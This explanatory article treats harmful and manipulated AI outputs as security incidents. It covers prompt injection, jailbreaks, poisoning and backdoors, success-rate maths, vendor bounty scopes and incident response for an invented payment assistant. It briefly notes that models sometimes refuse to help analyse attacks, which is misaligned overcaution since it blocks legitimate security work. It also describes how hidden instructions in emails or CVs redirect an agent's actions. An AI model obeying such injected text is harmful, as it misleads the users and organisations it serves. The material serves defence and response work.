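# Harmful and manipulated AI outputs as security incidents: output filtering, human review and adversarial training

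## What are harmful and manipulated outputs, and what causes them?

A harmful output is text, code or an action from an AI system that causes or risks harm, whether or not an attacker was involved. A manipulated output is one that an attacker has steered through the prompt, material the system reads, or its training data. An output can be harmful without being manipulated, as when a chatbot mistakenly gives a patient the wrong dose. It can also be both, as when a hiring tool passes a weak candidate because of text hidden in the candidate's CV. Neither case requires anyone to break into a server or steal a password. Organisations still treat some of these outputs as security incidents, meaning events that harm or endanger systems, data or people and are handled through the organisation's security response. Vendors classify others as content issues, meaning bad outputs that give the attacker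 no access to another person's data or account.

### From text to action

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The sequence given to the model is called its context. In a typical application, the context holds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, and any emails, documents or web pages the application has fetched for the task.

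*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses notation to describe how prompt injection arises. A developer writes a prompt *p*, the application supplies data *d*, the software joins them as *p*||*d*, and the model *F* evaluates *F*(*p*||*d*). The model receives a single string, and anyone who can write into *d* can put instructions there.

Other systems have also failed to separate commands from data, and have largely fixed the problem. Early telephone networks carried control commands on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that the weakness lasted until a redesign moved the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. SQL injection is a similar flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers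 now prevent it with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a request is command and which is data.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model does not distinguish internally between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. Putting markers around untrusted text or labelling it as untrusted helps, but the model reads the label as more text, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that such labels create no hard boundary.

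A bad sentence on a screen does harm only if somebody believes it or uses it, but when a program acts on a model's output, it can do harm without a person doing either. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how this works in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The model writes text in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it, a program reads that text and runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context. Software that repeats this loop to complete a task is called an agent. The model still only produces tokens, and the program around it sends the email, deletes the file or runs the code.

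In this invented example, a company's assistant reads supplier emails and proposes payments. When an email arrives with an invoice, the application places the email in the model's context, below an instruction to extract what the company owes. The model writes out a payee, an account number and an amount, and a payment program uses these values to queue the transfer. The assistant produces 10,000 outputs a day. Attackers have manipulated 10 of them, for instance by getting a different account number into the proposal, and the other 9,990 are acceptable. Like the rest, the manipulated outputs are correctly formatted and come from a system that is running normally.

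### The causes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer tried to prevent through training or filtering. The attacker is the user, such as a person who gets a public chatbot to write working malware.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions from an untrusted source. In the direct form, that source is again the user, who types instructions that override those of the application's developer. For example, a customer might get a shop's support assistant to disclose its confidential system prompt. The term overlaps with jailbreaking, since a jailbreak can also override a system prompt. The useful difference is that a jailbreak bypasses a restriction on what the model may produce, whereas prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions for a particular application.

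An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the system, by putting instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. In the payment example, anyone who can email the company can attempt it. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in theirs instructing the model to approve the application. NIST notes that the user is usually the victim of such attacks.

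An injection attempt does not always produce a manipulated output. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction in the input from a successful attack, in which the model follows that instruction instead of the user's task. A detector that recognises injected text in incoming mail therefore measures attempts rather than successes. The ten manipulated outputs a day at the invented company are successes, and the number of emails carrying an attempt would be larger.

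Attackers can also poison the training data long before anyone uses the system. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of fake reviews slipped into a dataset so that the finished model favours certain products. The best-known real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that kept learning from its conversations. Users taught it such bad behaviour that Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. NIST considers poisoning hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but adds that developers now gather text from so many public sources that planting a small share of it may be enough. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase in the input.

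Some bad outputs involve no attacker. CoSAI mentions an agent that closes a curtain when the user has only said "thanks". The framework calls it *abuse generation* when harmless prompts lead to profane or inappropriate replies. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies bad outputs caused by harmless text that happens to look like an instruction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and traces left by other software. A forwarded email thread in which a colleague once wrote "change the bank details" could misdirect the payment assistant much as an attack would. A responder might be unable to tell from the output alone whether there had been an attack.

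### Why the same prompt can fail once and then succeed

The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and in most applications the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that at the decisive point in an answer, the tokens that continue the user's task have a combined probability of 98%, and the tokens that begin to follow an injected instruction have 2%. About one run in fifty will then start following the injected instruction. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for later ones, so the rest of the answer tends to continue the same way. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the context often still differs between runs because an inbox has changed or a search has returned different pages.

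A tester therefore learns little from seeing an attack fail once. An investigator who replays the input after an incident may get a good answer, which is why CoSAI tells organisations to keep the raw outputs.

### Three defences and three rates

An output filter checks a model's output and can block, alter or reroute it before it reaches a user or tool. In human review, a person approves or corrects an output before it takes effect. The main threat to this defence is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. In adversarial training, a model is trained on inputs designed to cause failures so that it responds correctly to them.

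Two rates describe how well a filter or a reviewer sorts outputs:

- The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the filter or reviewer catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the filter or reviewer wrongly flags.

The detection rate and the false positive rate have different denominators, which is easy to overlook. At the invented company, the detection rate is a share of 10 outputs a day and the false positive rate is a share of 9,990. A filter could reach a 100% detection rate by flagging every output, so neither rate means much without the other.

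The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. For the same system, it can vary widely depending on which attacks are used. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of agents running on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model released in October 2024. The strongest attack already in the public test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, which raised the success rate to 81% on tasks held back for testing. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they are tested against are called adaptive attacks, and a success rate measured without them is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

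An average success rate can also obscure what matters most. CAISI tried to make the agent do widely different things, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. A low success rate for mass file theft may deserve more attention than a high one for harmless emails.

### What repeated attempts do to a small probability

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1−*p*. If attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1−*p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

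1 − (1−*p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt, reaches about 63% after 100 and exceeds 99% after 500. A defence that stops 99 in 100 attempts will therefore probably fail at least once against an attacker who can send a hundred emails for free.

Published measurements show how far real systems depart from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Anthropic model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's own figures for two later models. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. CAISI repeated five of its attack tasks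 25 times each. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

| Model tested | Source | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts (*k*) | Measured success within *k* | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
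| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, most clearly when *k* is large. This is probably because the single-attempt figure averages over attacks and tasks of very different difficulty. In an extreme case where 5 attacks out of 100 always work and the other 95 never do, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. Whenever *p* varies in this way, applying the formula to the average *p* gives an upper limit on the average success rate within *k* tries. The limit holds only for an attacker who keeps repeating the same attack, because one who learns from each failure raises *p*, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests.

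Whether an attack succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks often succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, but that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

A measured attack success rate of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and recorded no successful attacks. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in twenty. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these attacks closely, discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts, for which the same calculation gives 0.05%. He takes this as a sign that training has made the attacks much harder. He still advises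 against any deployment where one success could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might succeed where those attempts failed. Large numbers of motivated attackers tend to find an attack that works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

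Because repeated attempts help attackers, OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends limiting how often each user can query a model. This slows down someone testing jailbreaks, but it does much less to protect the payment assistant because that attacker never logs in. Each attempt arrives as a supplier email, which the company's own software submits to the model.

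## When does a bad output count as a security incident?

If one of those supplier emails got the payment assistant to propose a transfer to an attacker's account, nearly all security teams would readily call it an incident. They might be less sure if the assistant had misread a genuine invoice, or if a customer chatbot had promised a refund that the company does not give. The label determines which team responds and can affect whether the organisation must notify a regulator.

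### NIST's definition

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current terms. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is any event with a negative consequence, whatever its cause, so a power failure counts. A cybersecurity incident is, more narrowly, an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of data or systems. This wording comes from a 2014 US statute.

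This definition is older than today's language models, but many bad outputs fit it, including most manipulated outputs that expose or change data. A support assistant that shows one customer's records to another breaches confidentiality. An injected email that changes the account number in a payment proposal damages integrity, and an agent that deletes a shared folder on an attacker's instructions makes the files unavailable.

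"Without lawful authority" is harder to apply. If the assistant misreads a genuine invoice, the account number is just as wrong, but nobody has overstepped their authority. All seven of Nelson and colleagues' example incidents involve an attacker. So responders may not be able to classify a wrong account number until they know its cause.

The second part of the definition covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. An employee who jailbreaks the company chatbot to write malware probably breaks the acceptable use policy, so this can be an incident even if no data leaks. An organisation can bring more outputs under the definition by writing stricter policies. Read literally, "law" would also cover a hiring tool that discriminates illegally, which is probably broader than NIST intends, since the guidance addresses only adverse *cybersecurity*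 events.

An older NIST definition is looser. According to NIST's glossary entry for *cybersecurity incident*, version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework defined the term as a cybersecurity event whose impact on the organisation prompts a need for response and recovery. This definition mentions neither authority nor the three properties, but it does not settle whether a misread invoice is a cybersecurity event.

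### Definitions based on harm

Other organisations define incidents by harm. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), which a panel of experts wrote for security practitioners, compares several of their definitions. OWASP prefers the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, also accepts alleged harms and near misses, and requires only that the AI system played some part. OWASP's own working definition is wider because it includes outcomes that only raise risk.

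None of these definitions requires an attacker or a breach, so they cover the misread invoice and the invented refund. But a strict harm test can exclude events that NIST would include. If an attacker gets an assistant to expose a file and nobody opens it, the attack has jeopardized confidentiality, but it's hard to identify any harm. OWASP notes that some people call such cases "AI hazards".

The guide also lists signs of AI incidents and of ordinary cyber incidents to help responders distinguish them. For a running system, the AI signs include manipulated outputs and unexpected disclosure of internal data, while the cyber signs include unauthorised code execution. One event can produce both. OWASP gives the example of MathGPT, a prototype that used GPT-3 to write and run code for maths problems. Using only a prompt, researchers got it to reveal a secret key belonging to the application,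 so the manipulated output led directly to a conventional breach.

CoSAI sorts incidents into five domains: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Prompt injection and jailbreaking come under deployment. "Output manipulation" comes under user interaction and means forcing a system to produce harmful or misleading outputs, for example by crafting inputs that lead to false financial forecasts. A neighbouring entry, "hallucination exploitation", covers people who use a model's invented facts to spread misinformation.

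These categories overlap. An attacker who produces a false forecast through text hidden in a document has carried out both an indirect prompt injection and an output manipulation. The framework's summary also uses a different grouping, which puts unexpected or harmful outputs under performance failures, separate from security vulnerabilities. Finding an output in the taxonomy therefore doesn't settle whether it is a security incident. CoSAI leaves that decision to responders in a later triage step.

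### How vendors decide

AI vendors' published rules mostly cover whether to investigate or pay for an outside researcher's report, not when an output counts as an incident. Such reports usually concern vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could use, whereas an incident is something that has happened or is about to happen. The rules still indicate which outputs a vendor accepts as a security problem, though a vendor may well act on a report it won't pay for.

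Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains from it. As of June 2026, an injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. Getting a service to reveal its system prompt does not count as a vulnerability.

Microsoft assesses content issues separately. Its categories include hate speech, election misinformation, unfair treatment and information about chemical or biological weapons. It classifies each report as in or out of scope for investigation, without a severity rating. The classification depends partly on how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available elsewhere.

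Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top standard reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000. The article lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. Yet the qualifying bugs in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Both accounts can be correct if the only injections Google excludes are those that affect nothing beyond the model's text.

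TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the programme also excludes hallucinations, or facts that a model makes up. Google asks people to report content problems through the product's feedback function, which collects details of the model and the conversation. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes new reward categories for AI features in Chrome but mentions no change to the exclusion of jailbreaks.

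OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of outside text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. Other harmful actions by an agent can qualify if the harm is plausible and material. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular dangers such as biological risks. OpenAI also considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take specific steps to fix them.

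The three companies also ask whether the output gives anyone something new. Google (2023) already excluded harmful answers that people could find online, and OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that a search engine would find.

Smaller vendors' rules vary more. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 18% mentioned AI issues explicitly. Among the policies that did, they counted how often each type of problem was in or out of scope:

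| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they clearly show that vendors agree about problems that give someone unauthorised access but not about outputs that are merely bad. Their most common reasons for excluding a problem were that the report showed no measurable impact and that the model was behaving as expected.

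### EchoLeak and Air Canada

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and work documents. An attacker could send an email that made Copilot pass them confidential data, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards. The flaw is known as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OWASP reports that it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, that Microsoft has fixed it, and that no customers were compromised.

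OWASP lists a case involving Air Canada's chatbot as an AI incident, although there was no attacker. A passenger asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot described a policy that did not exist, and the airline then refused the passenger a refund. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

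The table applies each scheme to the two cases. For Google and OpenAI, it assumes the same problem in one of their own products.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues (NIST) | An incident if someone exploits it | Probably not an incident |
| OECD | Not an incident until it causes harm | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | Arguably a near miss | Incident |
| OWASP | Incident | Incident |
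| CoSAI | Indirect prompt injection | Loosely, "abuse generation" |
| Microsoft | Critical vulnerability | At most a content issue, with no rating |
| Google | In scope for a reward | Out of scope |
| OpenAI | In scope if it works at least half the time | Probably out of scope |

Some of these entries are debatable. NIST's definition includes events that "imminently" jeopardise data, and EchoLeak arguably did so because anyone with an email account could exploit it. But in Nelson and colleagues' example of a new vulnerability, the attacker both finds and exploits it. EchoLeak would certainly have been an incident if a criminal had used it first.

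Air Canada's actual policy remained unaltered, and the false version existed only in the chatbot's answer, which weakens the argument that the chatbot damaged the integrity of the airline's information. The case also doesn't fit neatly into Microsoft's content categories. The closest is "information integrity", but that covers false content created with intent to deceive, which the chatbot did not have. Microsoft could still choose to investigate, because its list is not exhaustive. CoSAI's "abuse generation" is also a loose fit, since its example is profanity rather than a wrong answer about fares.

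The vendors' rules treat EchoLeak as serious, although no customer lost data, and give little or no weight to an error that cost a passenger money. The OECD's definition covers the passenger's loss but not EchoLeak.

### What a CVSS score measures

EchoLeak's 9.3 is a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor records how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to do anything. The assessor also records whether the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component. Finally, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability each receive a value of 0.56 (high), 0.22 (low) or 0 (none). The formula combines these three values, *C*, *I* and *A*, as

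1 − (1−*C*)(1−*I*)(1−*A*).

A score of 9.3 can come from a simple attack over a network that needs no prior access or user action, spreads beyond the component, and causes a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability. With those answers, the expression above equals about 0.66. If the attack needed a click from the user, the final score would fall to 8.2, from the "critical" band to "high". Microsoft makes much the same distinction between its Critical and Important ratings.

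In the Air Canada case, all three losses are arguably "none", so the expression equals zero and the rules set the whole score to zero. A CVSS score rates a weakness in a system, so it depends on what an attacker could do, not on whether anyone was harmed. Version 4.0 can record a risk of physical injury, but neither version has an input for a false statement that costs someone money.

CVSS also accounts poorly for how often an attack succeeds. Attack complexity has only two settings, low and high, so an injection that works 5% of the time can receive the same score as one that works 95% of the time. The score doesn't change with the number of people affected. It also doesn't measure how dangerous a piece of information is, which a proposed severity scale for jailbreaks would have to do.

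OWASP suggests rating AI risks on broader grounds. Its guide rates likelihood separately from impact, which includes financial loss, legal penalties and reputational damage. It also rates "velocity", how fast the damage follows, because a false financial statement can make the news almost immediately. The Air Canada case would register under these ratings, but they involve more judgement than CVSS, and two organisations could easily rate the same output differently.

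### Should the definition be narrow or wide?

Google argues for a narrow scope in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, giving three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the bug bounty programme it started in October 2023. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session. They are hard to tell apart, so staff struggle to decide who reported one first. Any model may have an infinite number of them, which could make a complete fix impossible. Google still accepts that jailbreaks do real harm.

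The point about the user's own session holds for a chatbot that only displays text, but not for a system that can act, as MathGPT could. It also fails when the user uses the output elsewhere, since malware from a jailbroken chatbot harms people who never used the chatbot.

Bad outputs can be hard to reproduce. When one does not recur, Google says its staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the output appears only once in a hundred tries. They would need 299 independent tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred output at least once. OpenAI's 50% rule avoids this work, because five tries would reveal a qualifying hijack about 97% of the time. But the rule is a poor guide to danger. A hijack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent 20 emails would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts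 were independent.

The argument based on fixes is weaker. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature and call for protections around it. Prompt injection has traits of both. David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate it, yet Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all accept reports of injections that steal data. Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used without solving the general problem. The vendors' decisions seem to depend more on what an attacker gains than on whether a complete fix exists.

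The best argument for a narrow definition is that an incident should belong to the team that can fix it. A security team can revoke a stolen key or isolate a machine, but it has no special knowledge of bereavement fares. Its time is also limited. SecurityWeek reports that a surge in vulnerability reports produced with AI has overwhelmed some organisations and that the Internet Bug Bounty programme has paused new submissions. Under OWASP's wide definition, a chatbot that gave 10,000 answers a day and made a risky mistake in 1% of them would generate 100 incidents a day.

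But a narrow definition works only if someone else takes the reports that the security team rejects. OWASP warns that AI risks can otherwise fall between security and business teams. Its sample risk register assigns prompt injection to the heads of security and AI, and biased outputs to the chief risk officer or the legal department. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams can pass reports to each other. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 96 companies had no reporting channel, so a person with a complaint about one of them would have nowhere obvious to send it.

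There is also evidence that a narrow definition misses much of the harm. Piao and colleagues compared the vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database and found that most of the recorded incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because journalists and users can see and report an offensive or false answer, whereas a company may discover a data leak and not disclose it.

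Reporting and escalation don't need the same definition of an incident. An organisation can accept reports of any harmful output without asking whoever reports it to work out the cause. It can then send a case to the security team if there are signs of manipulation, if the output exposed or changed data without permission, or if an agent took an unauthorised action. The misread invoice would stay with the security team until somebody ruled out an attack, whereas the invented fare policy could go straight to customer service and the lawyers.

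The company that runs the application has to set up incident detection itself. CoSAI assigns this task to the application developers and organisations that use the underlying model, and makes model providers responsible for the model's robustness.

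## How is an output incident detected, contained and closed?

Overnight, an attacker sends the invented company 150 emails that look like routine supplier invoices. Each contains a hidden instruction to pay an account other than the supplier's. The payment assistant ignores the instruction in 147 of the emails and follows it in three, and by morning the payment program has queued three transfers worth €48,000. At 10:05 a monitoring rule raises an alert because the proposed payments to three different suppliers all use the same new account.

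Without that rule, the company might have noticed nothing. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026) that network monitoring records a manipulated answer as another successful request. They recommend combining rules that match known attack phrases, classifiers that judge what a text is trying to do, and checks for unusual behaviour. The alert at 10:05 came from a behavioural check. An attacker can't evade that check by rewording the email, but using a separate account for each supplier would have evaded it.

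Microsoft suggests watching for odd patterns in outputs, spikes in user complaints and changes in behaviour after an update. It warns that organisations without such signals may first hear of a problem from customers or social media. In this case, the first complaint would come from an unpaid supplier, perhaps weeks after the money had gone.

Some attacks leave even less to detect. Microsoft describes a finance analyst who uses an unapproved AI tool to summarise a news article. Hidden instructions in the article make the summary strongly negative. The tool sends no data out and changes no files, so the only visible effect is a misleading summary that might influence a decision. Microsoft's response plan therefore starts with finding out which AI tools staff use.

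### The records an investigator needs

The alert shows that something is wrong with three proposals, but not why. The assistant might have misread the invoices, or a supplier group might really have moved its accounts to one bank. Only the records from that night can show which happened, since running the emails again may give different answers. The table draws on lists from CoSAI and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body.

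| Record | What it shows in the payment case |
|---|---|
| Full prompt and system prompt version | Whether the hidden text reached the model, and which standing instructions applied |
| Raw output | The account number that the model wrote |
| Retrieved emails and documents | Which message contained the instruction |
| Tool calls, with their values, approvals and results | Whether the program queued the transfer, and whether anyone approved it |
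| Model and filter versions, and other settings | Whether the trouble began after an update |
| User or system identity, and time | Which account ran the task, and when |
| Trace ID | Which entries in the different logs belong to the same task |

Investigators need the trace ID because the email server, the model and the payment program keep separate logs. At 10,000 outputs a day, the assistant produces one every nine seconds on average, so matching log entries by time alone would cause mistakes. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend software that gives every step of a task the same identifier, so investigators can follow the task from the incoming email to the bank transfer.

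These records contain names, bank details and private correspondence. Many AI systems keep few logs and delete them early to protect privacy, and Microsoft advises organisations to resolve the conflict between privacy and logging before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues would keep the logs but treat them as an archive of sensitive data, with tight access controls, a fixed retention period and masking where possible.

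When full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man centre suggests keeping a redacted version, or a hash with details such as the time and the user. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one character of the text changes the code. If somebody still has a suspect email, investigators can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the model received, but they can't read the hidden instruction from the hash alone.

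Redaction causes a different problem for the payment assistant. Masking bank details protects the suppliers but also hides the field that the attacker changed. The company could instead replace each account number with a consistent code, so that investigators could see a change without seeing the number.

Retention periods involve a similar compromise. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company discovering that an injection attack has been working for three weeks. If the company deleted its logs after 14 days, it would have no record of the first week.

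### The first hour

Someone has to be in charge before the response can begin. Meghnagi and colleagues identify at least four possible owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the legal or privacy office. CoSAI's sample plan gives an incident commander the authority to declare an incident and take a model offline, while engineers do the technical work.

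The commander also has to set a severity. Meghnagi and colleagues describe an OWASP method that scores an incident from 1 to 4 in five categories, including availability, data, and reputation and finance, and takes the highest score as the overall severity. The payment assistant is still running normally, so it might score 1 for availability, but a 4 for reputation and finance would make the whole incident critical, whereas averaging the scores would give a lower severity.

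Microsoft divides the technical response into three stages. The first aims to reduce active harm within an hour through quick measures such as blocking known bad inputs and restricting access. Under the test in Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, responders should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause.

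The company has several options:

- **Disable the payment tool.** The assistant can still read invoices and draft proposals, but no money moves. This is the safest choice, though suppliers may have to wait for payment.
- **Require human approval.** Checking all 10,000 outputs for a minute each would take 167 hours of work a day, so the company would have to limit this to proposals that change a supplier's bank details.
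- **Tighten the output filter.** A rule that blocks the attacker's account number would take minutes to add, but the attacker could simply open another account.
- **Quarantine the source.** Moving the 150 emails out of the assistant's reach stops it from processing them again.
- **Return to an earlier model.** This makes sense if the trouble began with an update. For prompt injection it may backfire, because older models are often easier to manipulate. In the figures that Schneier quoted from Anthropic, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5.

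The Isle of Man centre recommends reversible measures. Meghnagi and colleagues add that a company should be able to cut an agent's access to one tool within minutes, without reinstalling the whole application. Otherwise its only quick option may be a complete shutdown.

### Copying the evidence first

Several of these measures destroy evidence. Clearing an assistant's memory removes whatever the attacker planted there, and changing the system prompt removes the instructions the model had during the incident. Restoring the old settings may not reproduce the bad output, so if the output wasn't saved, it may be impossible to recover.

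CoSAI therefore tells responders to make forensic copies before containment. They can still follow Microsoft's rule of "containment before investigation", because copying evidence takes much less time than studying it. The company can pause the payment queue at once, because a pause erases nothing. It can then copy the emails, logs and settings before it quarantines or changes anything. If the company runs its own model, CoSAI also tells it to copy the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A company that uses a vendor's model can usually record only the version name.

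CoSAI's own sample procedure for prompt injection doesn't follow this advice. It moves from detection to containment, which can include removing content from retrieved documents, and records the full details of the attack only at the end. A company that automated these steps as written could delete the injected text before saving it.

### The first day and the lasting fix

Microsoft's second stage covers the next 24 hours. Responders look for related cases and extend the first measures to them, using automation because there may be thousands of items to check. At the invented company, a search for the hidden text finds the 147 emails that failed. The team also checks earlier payments for changed account numbers, in case the attacker began weeks ago.

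Meghnagi and colleagues advise asking what the attacker did and what else the attacker could have reached. If the assistant can search all supplier correspondence, the same emails might have exposed contracts or prices. The tool logs should show whether the assistant accessed that information.

Investigators may want an AI model to help read this material. CoSAI warns that such a tool can become a target, since the evidence contains instructions written to manipulate a model. Meghnagi and colleagues say that a model's safety training can also make it refuse to analyse an attack. They suggest arranging access to alternative models beforehand, for example one running in an isolated environment.

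Reading violent or exploitative outputs may also upset the responders. Microsoft recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks, and admits that this reduces the team's capacity.

The third stage fixes the source of the problem and can take days or weeks. Microsoft includes classifier updates, model adjustments and wider system changes in this stage. It regards lists of blocked inputs as useful in an emergency but a losing strategy in the long run, because attackers adapt. For the payment assistant, the best fix is probably outside the model. The payment program could ignore any account number the model proposes and take the number from the company's supplier records. Staff would change those records only after calling the supplier on a known phone number. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant propose the wrong amount, but it could no longer redirect the money to a new account.

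### Why replaying the prompt cannot prove a fix

An engineer who has changed the system prompt may want to test the change by replaying one of the three successful emails. Suppose each email had a 2% chance of working, in line with three successes in 150. The replay would then give a clean answer 98% of the time even if the change had no effect, and fifty clean replays in a row would still happen about 36% of the time.

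More trials give stronger evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Let *p* be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that the attack works on one trial. The probability of *n* independent trials with no failures is (1−*p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1−*p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p*, so

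*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no useful answer |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of about 1% is still plausible, because a higher rate would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who sent another 300 emails would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

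The bound holds only if no trial fails. One failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%. If the engineer then adjusts the fix, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

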